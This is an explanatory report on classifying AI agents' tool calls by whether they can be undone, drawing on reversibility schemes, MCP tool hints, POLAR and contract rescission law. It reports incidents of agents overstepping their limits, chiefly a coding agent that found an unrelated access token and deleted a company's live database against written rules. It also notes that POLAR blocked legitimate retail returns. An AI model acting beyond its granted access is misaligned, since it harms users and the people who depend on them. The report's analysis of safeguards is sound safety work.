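# Which AI agent actions can be undone: classification by the law of rescission, cooling-off periods and payment finality

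## What it means for an agent's action to be undone

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can send an email, edit a file, run code or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot writes text that a person may use or ignore. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) likens the older systems to copilots and agents to autopilots. It dates OpenAI's first agent, which ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser, to January 2025.

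Users can undo some of an agent's actions but not others. They can restore a file to its earlier version in a moment, but an email stays in the recipient's inbox. Agents also make mistakes quickly, so anyone who builds or uses one has to choose which actions it can take immediately and which must first be delayed or reviewed. It makes sense to base that choice partly on which mistakes someone could repair afterwards.

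Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip reads each one, identifies the vendor and amount, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense software. To use anything outside itself, the model makes a tool call, which is one request to one tool with the details filled in, such as a request to send a particular message and attachment to a particular address. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model.

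The tool call is the natural place for a check, because it is the last point at which other software can inspect an action before it takes effect. Researchers can also count tool calls. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to rate nearly a million of them one at a time, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link customers' requests into whole sessions. Examining calls individually can miss harm that arises from a sequence. For example, opening a confidential file and emailing a customer are each harmless alone, but an agent that does the first and then the second could reveal the file's contents.

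Most agent products already attach permissions to tools. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to always run, require approval or stay blocked, and so might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for invitations. These settings specify what the agent may do, but not what happens if the agent does it wrongly. For example, the same password can delete a folder whether it has three copies elsewhere or none. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from this gap.

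### Nine seconds in April

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, set out the steps in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, the test copy of the system, when a login credential failed to match. It looked for another and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, the company that hosted the database, a single request to delete a storage volume. It had guessed that the volume belonged only to the test copy.

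Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's servers ran the request as they would any other with a valid token. The token covered the whole account, which Crane says he did not know. His project also had written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop the agent.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered.

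On Sunday Crane announced that he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and that the data was back. Both men spoke to ABC News, where Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the restoration took about thirty minutes once they had connected. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, but the restoration could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

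The outcome looks stranger beside two other cases at the same company, neither of which the customers blamed on an agent. Eleven days earlier, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) had sent the same deletion request for the wrong volume and asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether any copy survived. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and nobody in the thread mentioned offsite backups. After the PocketOS story broke, docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and did not get it. A command inside the database had destroyed that customer's records but left the volume intact, and the customer was told that Railway cannot roll back individual commands unless the customer has made backups.

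Whether an action can be reversed depends not only on the command but also on what copies exist, who can reach them and how the damage happened. It may also depend on who is asking, which is a poor basis for planning. Crane had a viral post and the chief executive's attention, while the customer of 13 April had a support thread.

### Restoration, compensation, and neither

People use "undo" to mean at least two things. One is exact restoration, which puts the earlier state back. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it: a full record of the prior state exists, the person responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Changes to private files often meet all three. In November 2026 an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University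 of Chicago, and the notes were later recovered through the file-storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

PocketOS fails two of the three requirements. Only Railway could restore the data, and by then the renters and rental firms had been acting without it for a day. A similar case from February 2026 fails only one, because recovery needed outside help. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes letting an agent clean up duplicate cloud resources. The agent destroyed the live system behind his course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and every snapshot he could see. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get their attention, he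 had moved to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. During those 24 hours, he had to face the possibility that the data was gone for good. Engineers' formal classifications give a separate category to cases like these, where recovery is possible but depends on someone else.

Restoring an earlier state can go wrong in two ways. First, it can destroy later work. If a colleague has worked on the file since the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy erases her work along with the mistake. Second, it can restore the wrong thing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, meaning the record of the conversation and what the agent has gathered so far, from the changes it has made to the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but if the agent has deleted a database, this removes the agent's record of the deletion without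 restoring the database.

Compensation leaves the original act in place and adds a second act to make up for it. A refund is the usual example. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. This shows the limits of compensation, because the recipient has now read two messages and may already have acted on the first. Compensation is useful for planning when someone can state its cost in advance. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete function does not prove that all the consequences are limited.

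"Compensation" is a poor word for a repair that takes a large, open-ended amount of work. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's story that an agent had deleted the finished season of a competition show. The backup system had failed but the raw footage survived, so the makers had to edit the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human error, not AI. A second edit gives viewers a programme, but calling it "compensation" obscures the months of repeated work.

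Some acts have no remedy in either sense, and disclosure is the clearest example. Once an outsider has read a secret, they still know it after the message is deleted. The disclosure may lead to a payment later, but nobody could have stated the amount beforehand.

### Irreversible does not mean serious

Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. An email telling the wrong colleague that the meeting starts at three can't be recalled, but it does no harm. A mistaken order for $9,000 of office chairs is a large error, but it is easy to reverse if the shop takes returns. When Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, its example was an email to a customer, and most emails to customers are routine.

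A reversible action can still do harm. A refund that takes ten days does not help a buyer who needed the money for rent before then. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from severity, and they also separate it from authorization. Any tool call therefore raises three questions: whether the agent may make it, how bad a mistake would be, and what anyone could do about the mistake afterwards.

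This report uses four cases throughout the legal and technical material, all involving an imaginary office agent with access to its user's files, browser, bank account and mail.

| Action | The way back | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | The user puts back the saved version | A few minutes |
| Buying a $400 ticket that the buyer can cancel for 24 hours | Cancel for a refund, until the 24 hours run out | Little on the first day, up to $400 afterwards |
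| Sending $20,000 by instant transfer to a new payee | None that the payer controls; the recipient or a bank must cooperate | Up to $20,000 |
| Emailing a confidential attachment to customers | None | Depends on the contents, with no obvious ceiling |

The user might have set all four actions to "always allow", and the permission would look identical for each. The table also rests on assumptions that can fail. The file is recoverable only if something saved the earlier version, as Dropbox did for Baude. The ticket purchase is compensable at hour 23 but perhaps a total loss at hour 25. Reversing the transfer depends as much on the new payee as on the amount, since a supplier of ten years will probably return a mistaken payment, while a stranger may have emptied the account within minutes. A follow-up asking customers not to open the attachment is likely to prompt them to open it.

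### Before the act or after it

Safeguards against a mistaken action can apply before or after it takes effect. A hold pauses the action beforehand so that a person or program can review it. A confirmation is a hold that ends when a person approves the action. An undo window lets someone reverse the action for some time after it takes effect.

The two parties to the PocketOS affair favored different safeguards. Crane demanded confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Railway extended its undo window to the interface the agent had used, which had deleted volumes at once, while the dashboard had always kept them for 48 hours. That change would very likely have been enough for this accident. Crane noticed the deletion and raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he could have recovered the volume the same afternoon,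 before any renter reached a counter.

An undo window would not have been enough if the agent had emailed the database to a stranger. It protects only against effects that can still be reversed, and only if someone notices in time, but it barely inconveniences the user when the agent is right. A hold works on any action, including disclosure, but it delays correct actions as well as mistaken ones. Holding every edit to a private file would make the agent much less useful, and an undo button for the confidential attachment would give no real protection.

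Some features sold as undo are holds. An email service that lets a user "unsend" a message for a few seconds has usually not sent it yet. The payments industry deliberately uses both holds and undo. In *Build the Undo First*, Safahi (2026) recalls from a career in payments that a merchant can void a charge before it settles, a bank can hold one that looks wrong, and a customer can dispute one afterwards, under rules about who bears the loss.

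Courts and legislatures have long had to decide which transactions to unwind, how late, and who bears the loss, including when people had already spent the money or resold the goods. Their decisions provide tests for when a reversal is still possible and fair. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example from the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. Someone authorised to spend $100 on a courier spends $150, and if that exceeds their authority, they owe the extra $50. A software agent has no money of its own, so the loss has to fall on its user, its maker or the courier. Riedl and Desai also point out that computer science tends to model the user and the agent but leave out the third party they deal with. Courts have to consider that party, because a reversal that helps one person usually takes something from another.

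## Technical classes of reversibility

Database engineers were undoing partly completed work long before AI agents existed. Some database jobs run for hours, and locking their records the whole time delays every shorter job that needs the same records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. If the fourth transaction fails, the first three remain in effect, so the database guarantees that either every transaction completes or compensating transactions run to amend the ones that did.

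*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 budget for a trip. To save time, the agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but their €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight, so the traveler has paid €900 for an abandoned trip.

Compensation can leave traces. According to the website Enterprise Integration Patterns, when a bank reverses a mistaken transfer, both the original transfer and the reversal stay on record. According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, programmers have to write compensation steps separately for each application, because they depend on what each original step did. A travel company can write these steps for its own bookings, but an agent that uses other firms' tools depends on each firm to have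 written a cancellation step and told callers about it.

### Four classes and a ratio

*Revisable by Design*, which cites sagas as an influence, sorts an agent's actions into four classes. It calls an action idempotent if the action leaves the outside world unchanged, as reading a file does. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state, as when a traveler cancels a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action cannot be compensated for, or only at prohibitive cost.

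The definition of an exact inverse is mathematical. Write exec(*a*) for the effect of carrying out action *a*. The action is reversible if there is another action, *a*⁻¹, such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The circle means "after", and id is the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Doing the action and then its inverse must have the same result as doing neither. The paper's example is creating a file and then deleting it.

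"Idempotent" is a poor label for the harmless class. Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, including actions that can do harm, such as deleting a file.

The paper then defines a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Suppose the office agent has exactly four tools, which edit private files, buy tickets, send instant transfers and send email. Only the first is reversible, so ρ is 1/4. Adding four tools that read files, search mail, check the bank balance and open web pages raises ρ to 5/8, although the agent can do exactly as much damage as before. The ratio is therefore a rather crude description of the agent's tools.

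These classes are meant to predict how hard it will be to change course when a user revises the instructions partway through a task and the new ones conflict with something the agent has already done. According to the paper's main proposition, undoing an idempotent action costs nothing, and undoing a reversible one costs whatever its inverse costs, which is usually little. A compensable action always carries some cost, whatever algorithm the agent uses. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

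Each of these results follows directly from the definitions, so the proposition mostly restates them. In practice, it means that a better model or planner cannot remove these costs once the agent has acted. Someone has to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function, or schedule the irreversible steps last.

A stronger corollary is wrong as stated. It says that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* with unavoidable costs, which would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often. But an agent with a ratio of 1/4 might call its one harmless tool a hundred times and then send a single email. That run contains one action with unavoidable costs, while the corollary predicts at least 75.

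### Five classes and the question of who can undo

Waghmare and Sufi's scale has five classes, each with a recovery test and a suggested policy.

| Class | Recovery test | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the person responsible can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
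| R2, compensable | Some further step is known to make good the effect, and someone can state and cap its cost in advance | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

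Under "never act alone", a person can still authorize the action. The software that Waghmare and Sufi released applies simpler rules than those in the policy column. By default, it asks for approval of any action that is compensable or harder to reverse, and otherwise leaves the user's existing permissions in force.

The main difference from *Revisable by Design* is in the restorable class. The mathematical definition requires only that an inverse exist. Waghmare and Sufi also consider who can carry it out and who has observed the action. The PocketOS deletion had an inverse, but only Railway could run it. The deletion is therefore hard to recover on the five-class scale, which fits Crane's experience that weekend.

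The same conditions explain why an audit log does not make an action restorable. A log that holds every old value provides the full record of the earlier state, but it gives nobody the authority to write those values back and does nothing about outsiders who saw the new ones. For example, a bank statement records a $20,000 transfer and shows the customer's earlier balance, but the customer has no power to restore that balance.

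### One email, three classes

The schemes disagree about sending email, one of the most common agent actions. *Revisable by Design* classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a third classification. It proposes that financial firms describe their agents in a common vocabulary, which includes a list of twelve action classes. Mike Hsu, the lead author, is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The table merges two pairs of classes that share a grade.

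| What the agent does | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Reads data; analyzes or computes | Not applicable |
| Drafts for a person; recommends or routes | Fully reversible |
| Writes internal records, such as case notes | Reversible |
| Commits internal changes, such as merging code | Semi-reversible |
| Communicates with outsiders | Hard to reverse |
| Transacts within bounds, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
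| Moves funds | Irreversible |
| Files with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Changes access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| Creates other agents or delegates to them | Amplifying |

A bank can easily apply the list because its permission systems already make the same distinctions. However, the list does not rank actions strictly by reversibility. Blocking a card comes after emailing a customer even though it is easier to undo, and "amplifying" describes risk. The grade for access changes makes sense because nobody can undo what someone did with a permission, even though an administrator can usually withdraw the permission itself in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes in their hard-to-recover class.

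In a team of agents, one may retrieve data, a second prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so the team moves money although no single agent has every capability needed. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify the team's combined action as well as each member's.

Whether a sent email can be undone depends largely on what the recipient does. Trofimov and Novikov describe a buyer who withdraws an offer after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal applies to the offer but does not reverse the supplier's action, which the buyer's software may never detect. A correction works well for a wrong meeting time that nobody has acted on yet, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential attachment.

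Software that receives only a request to send a message can't reliably distinguish these cases, so the strictest of the three answers is the safest default. But combined with the "never act alone" policy, that default would stop an agent from sending a customer even a delivery date without approval.

Waghmare and Sufi make one exception to the strict rule. When a notification is only incidental to a change, they class the change by whether someone can reverse the change itself. If an agent moves a calendar entry and this alerts twelve guests, the action could still count as restorable. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every such notification would assign higher classes.

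### From tool call to class

When the office agent asks to edit a private file, Waghmare and Sufi's classifier first looks up the tool in a registry, where each record gives a class, a reason and a link to the evidence. The class reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. Overwriting a file without a saved copy can destroy the old text, so the classifier initially classes the edit as irreversible.

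The classifier then checks a list of rules about the call's arguments (the details the agent filled in) and applies the first rule that matches. If the agent asked only to preview the edit, a rule lowers the class to no effect. If no rule matches, the action keeps its starting class. A good rule for lowering the class matches a specific harmless form rather than just checking that alarming words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT looks like it only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

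A call with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect. A tool that edited the file and mailed it to a customer would be irreversible even if the user had copies. A tool with no registry record and no description from a trusted source also counts as irreversible.

The firm that runs the agent can override a class if it records a reason. For example, it can class a file edit as restorable if other software saves a copy and confirms it before the edit runs. Otherwise the edit remains irreversible. No override can lower the class of a disclosure.

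An optional guard also checks earlier calls. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. So an agent that had opened a confidential file could not email a customer without approval.

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of the argument rules, and the classifier gave the expected answer every time. They had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the code follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

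### What the protocol's hints leave out

Many tools already carry labels of another kind. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and each tool can carry four yes-or-no hints:

- whether it only reads
- whether its changes are destructive
- whether repeating the same call is safe
- whether it deals with an open world of outside parties

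According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the default for a tool without hints is the most cautious assumption, that it may modify or destroy data, have further effects if called again, and interact with external systems. The post also warns that hints guarantee nothing. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so applications should not rely on labels from unfamiliar servers.

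Many servers omit these hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found no hints on 58.8%. Each server labeled either all of its tools or none. In Trofimov and Novikov's larger census of 98,291 tools, 26.0% had no hints, but that share rises to 47.2% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and gave all of them the full set of hints.

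Even a complete and accurate set of hints leaves out most of what a person needs to know about recovery. Waghmare and Sufi point out that no hint specifies an inverse action, the person with authority to run it, the price of compensation or how long recovery remains possible. A "destructive" hint on Railway's deletion request would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the backups sat on the same volume, or that a deletion made through the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours.

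Trofimov and Novikov add that before an agent can undo an action, it must find out whether the action happened. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may receive money it never paid. The agent could resolve this by querying the payment's status, or by using a reference number that lets the supplier's system recognize the second attempt as a repeat and return the original result. The hints have no field for either. One field indicates whether repeating the action is safe, but it does not supply the reference number.

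Waghmare and Sufi translated trusted hints into their own classes to measure how much the missing information matters. They class a read-only tool as "no effect" and any other tool that reaches outsiders as "irreversible". The remaining tools are "hard to recover" if they are destructive and "restorable" if they are not. No tool is classed as "compensable", because no hint describes a refund or a cancellation.

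The hints could be compared with the registry for 481 tools, and they gave a different class for 118 (24.5%). The hints were stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. Under a policy that requires approval from the compensable class upward, relying on the hints instead of the registry would add an approval for 41 tools and remove one for 20. Ten of those 20 are read-only according to the hints but irreversible according to the registry. That gap is alarming if the registry is right, but its labels are also drafts.

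### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It lists 62.1% of them as no-effect, 5.8% as restorable, 3.4% as compensable, 7.3% as hard to recover and 21.5% as irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible (115).

These figures count available tools, not how often agents use them. Anthropic measured use with a different method and estimated that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. The two sets of results are compatible if agents spend most of their time reading and editing, but neither can substitute for the other.

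AI drafted the registry's labels, so Waghmare and Sufi arranged a review of 150 of them. Sufi did the review, also with AI assistance. He rated 148 tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His rating matched the registry's label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six.

The two sets of labels matched for 75 of 148 tools, or 51%. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because there is little reason to think all of his ratings are right. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was plainly wrong, because it put a browser search tool in the no-effect class and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. The sample also skews the figure, since it includes every restorable and compensable tool in the registry, and the labels hardly ever matched in those rare classes. Weighting each class by its actual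 share of the registry would raise the agreement to about 74%.

The figure also doesn't measure independent agreement, which requires at least two people to label the same tools without seeing each other's answers or a suggested one. Here, a coauthor of the scheme reviewed AI suggestions about labels that AI had drafted. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this limitation and decline to calculate an agreement statistic.

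*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-designed check of a simpler question, whether a tool is destructive or not. Two AI models from different companies labeled 366 tools, neither seeing the other's labels. They agreed on 89%, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect). Two people then labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels, settling each label by discussion. They felt sure about 56 and matched the models' label on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labeled the tool destructive and the people had not. This is respectable agreement on a yes-or-no question, but nobody has yet shown the same for five classes.

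Sufi's ratings matched the registry's on 58 of the 68 tools it placed at the two ends of the scale, in the no-effect or irreversible classes. In the three middle classes they matched on only 17 of 80 tools, and on just one of the 31 labeled restorable. He usually rated the restorable tools as compensable or worse. Waghmare and Sufi trace such differences to assumptions about who might have seen a change, who could repair it and whether to count possible failures. A firm that lets its agents act freely on "restorable" actions is relying on the label with which Sufi agreed least often.

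### Searching for an inverse

Research on planning and machine learning assesses reversibility by which states an agent can reach, rather than from a list of labels. Classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a reward, researchers worried about side effects, since an agent can earn its reward while ruining something the reward does not account for. Krakovna and colleagues penalized actions that reduce the range of states the agent can still reach. Eysenbach and colleagues had the agent learn to reset itself, so that it could avoid states from which it could not reliably return. Both methods learn from experience, which works in a simulator, but an office agent cannot make thousands of payments to learn which ones are recoverable.

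*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planners' idea of a way back but replaces the trial and error with rules that people write. Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches the rules for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the rule author's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 afterwards. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss might be a cancellation fee, for example. Effects that nobody can undo score 0.

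The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete way to undo the call. If the rule that lets the buyer cancel the $400 ticket for 24 hours has a weight of 0.99, the purchase scores 0.99 at hour 23 and 0 at hour 25. If the agent also plans to email the itinerary to a client, and the rules treat that email as an outside effect, the purchase and the email together score 0 from the start.

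Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. The retail calls that POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers legitimately request even though they may be hard to reverse.

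POLAR's airline gains give no evidence that searching for a way to undo a change works better than simply refusing to make it. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every change. The tested model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. POLAR also never runs the undo sequence it finds, so it only predicts that the undo would work.

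### Trying the undo

Waghmare and Sufi ran some undo procedures on invented files, databases and web forms. They chose the cases to test particular claims in the registry, so the results can't be used to estimate how often recovery succeeds in ordinary use. They are still useful because several procedures failed in ways that a label does not show.

Git, which programmers use to keep the history of their code, stores each set of changes as a commit. The registry labels committing as restorable because a command called a soft reset moves the history back by one commit. This worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the reset removed her commit from the history instead of the agent's.

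In SQLite, a small database program, the obvious way for an agent to undo creating a table is to delete it. If someone has added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroys that row too. A test that compared the database before and after would still show a perfect recovery, because the database matches its original state exactly. Deleting some tables also left an empty internal table behind. This residue is harmless, but it makes the deletion compensation rather than exact restoration.

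The web form tests examined whether an unsaved draft survives when an agent closes the browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, came back empty in all three. When the page saved every edit on the user's computer, plain text survived in all three browsers. The test setups differed too much to attribute the differences to the browsers themselves. Still, closing a tab was harmless on one page and destroyed work on another, and the registry has only one label for that action.

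The file experiments examined the case where restoring an old copy erases a colleague's later edit. For example, a draft contract lists a fee of $4,000 in its second paragraph and delivery in June in its fifth. The agent saves a copy, then mistakenly changes the fee to $400. A colleague who hasn't noticed the error later changes June to July. When the user discovers the agent's mistake and restores the saved copy, this corrects the fee but also changes delivery back to June, and the colleague has no reason to recheck a paragraph she has already corrected.

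Waghmare and Sufi compared that method with two more careful ones. One restores the saved copy only if the file is still as the agent left it. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The comparison shows that the agent changed the fee and someone else changed the month, so the merge can undo the fee change alone. They tried each method on four test files, with the same result every time.

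| Method | Colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague changed the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Write back the saved copy | Erases her edit | Erases her edit |
| Write back only if nothing has changed since | Stops, leaving both edits | Stops, leaving both edits |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps hers | Stops, leaving both edits |

None of these methods includes the classifier, so a firm that relies on the restorable label has to supply its own. The tests also covered only edits made one after another, so they don't show what happens if the colleague is typing during the restoration.

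The merge has to stop when both edits change the same line. Suppose the colleague did notice the $400, thought it a little low, and changed it to $450. She may have been correcting a mistake, or she may have agreed the new figure with the client based on what the agent wrote. The merge has the same three versions of the file to compare in either case, so someone has to ask her. Courts face a similar question when a third party has relied on a contract that one side wants to undo.

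## Rescission: when courts unwind a contract

Rescission unwinds a contract so that each side gives back what it received. It cancels both completed and future duties, whereas termination, the usual response to a serious breach, cancels only future ones. In *Peter Long and Partners v Burns* (1956), an English appeal judge described a rescinded contract as "avoided ab initio", meaning from the beginning. English judges worked out many of the rules in disputes over cars, shares and land, which someone had often used or resold before the dispute reached court.

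### Void and voidable

A void contract never had legal effect, while a voidable one is valid until a party entitled to set it aside does so. The difference matters most to people outside the contract. In *Babcock v Lawson* (1880), Lord Justice Bramwell held that a person who acquires goods by fraud has a voidable title. That person can sell the goods to an honest buyer, who keeps them if the sale comes before the victim sets the first contract aside. If the first contract was void, the fraudster has no title to sell, and even an honest buyer must give the goods up.

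This happened in Shogun Finance v Hudson (2003). A rogue used a stolen driving licence to get a car on credit. According to the earlier Court of Appeal judgment, the finance company compared the signatures on faxed copies of the licence and the agreement and decided that they matched. The rogue then sold the car to Mr Hudson for £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that the rogue had never owned the car and could not sell it. Hudson lost although he had bought in good faith, and it made no difference how quickly the finance company had reacted.

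### Grounds for rescission

Regret is not a ground. Tamblyn, in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, lists four defects that make a contract voidable:

- misrepresentation, a false statement that helped persuade the other side to agree
- duress, which is illegitimate pressure such as a threat
- undue influence, the abuse of a relationship of trust
- unconscionable conduct, which exploits another person's serious disadvantage

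A court can rescind a contract for misrepresentation even if the false statement was not a lie. In Derry v Peek (1889), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Misrep Remedies*, Lord Herschell explained that someone seeking rescission has to prove only that the statement was false and brought about the contract. A claim for damages for deceit also requires proof of fraud.

English courts treat very few mistakes as serious enough to affect a contract, and those few make it void rather than voidable. A buyer who misjudges an item's value or forgets that she already owns one still has a valid contract.

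A court may refuse to rescind a contract over a minor false statement when the buyer's real complaint is the price. In William Sindall v Cambridgeshire County Council (1993), builders had bought land from the council for over £5 million in 1988. After its value collapsed, they discovered a sewer under the site that the council's officers had not known about. Altering the sewer would have cost about £20,000, but the builders wanted to return the land and recover the whole price. The Court of Appeal found no ground for rescission. It added that, even if there had been one, it would have awarded damages instead under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which allows this when the false statement was not fraudulent. The Act requires judges to compare the loss from the misstatement with the loss that rescission would cause the other side. One judge said rescission would have given the builders a "windfall".

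### What each side gives back

The person who rescinds must also return what they received, even to a wrongdoer. In *Spence v Crawford* (1939), a case about a sale of shares, Lord Wright said of a fraudulent defendant that "he must not be robbed", and described the remedy's purpose as compensation rather than punishment.

Davies and Hare, in *Limits of rescission for misrepresentation*, describe Deutsche Bank's claim for about $177 million under a loan to Unitech. Unitech argued that it could rescind the loan because the bank had misled it about LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. But rescission would have required Unitech to return the outstanding principal, about $120 million. Since Unitech would owe at least that much whoever won, the Court of Appeal ordered it to pay that amount before the trial.

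### Affirmation and delay

A person with a good ground for rescinding a contract can still lose the right to do so. The common law recognizes four bars, which are facts that end this right.

The first is affirmation, choosing to keep the contract after learning what was wrong with it. In Long v Lloyd (1958), the buyer of a lorry found serious defects and then sent it on another long journey. The Court of Appeal held that he had affirmed the purchase by his conduct, without needing to announce a decision. Tamblyn cites other cases in which people affirmed by continuing to collect dividends on shares, use goods or live in a house. US courts have also treated the first clear choice as final, according to a judgment on FindLaw, although the two sides can later agree to revive the contract.

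Lapse of time is harder to justify as a separate bar to rescission. In *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), a man had bought a painting in 1944 after the seller told him, honestly but wrongly, that it was by Constable. He learned the truth five years later when he tried to sell it. He could still have returned the painting, but the Court of Appeal held that he was too late to rescind.

Tamblyn objects that the buyer waited only because he still believed the seller's statement, and that counting this time against him favors sellers whose misstatements take longest to discover. On this view, courts don't need to count the years separately. They can treat a person's inaction after learning the truth as affirmation of the contract, and they can directly consider whether the other side has spent the money or otherwise changed its position.

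Later judges have moved towards Tamblyn's position. In Salt v Stratstone (2015), the Court of Appeal doubted Leaf. According to Davies and Hare, it held that delay should bar rescission only where it amounts to laches, meaning delay that would make the remedy unfair. An Illinois judgment in the Caselaw Access Project similarly requires some change in the property or the parties, as well as the passing of time, before delay bars rescission. It cites a case in which a court rescinded a sale of shares for fraud after five years, the same delay for which the buyer of the painting in Leaf was refused rescission.

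### From exact to substantial restoration

The third bar applies when the parties cannot return to where they started. In Clarke v Dickson (1858), an investor wanted to hand back shares in a partnership, but by then he had obligations to the other partners. Mr Justice Crompton compared him to a butcher who is deceived by a farmer into buying live cattle, slaughters them, sells the meat and then asks for his money back, although he can no longer return the cattle.

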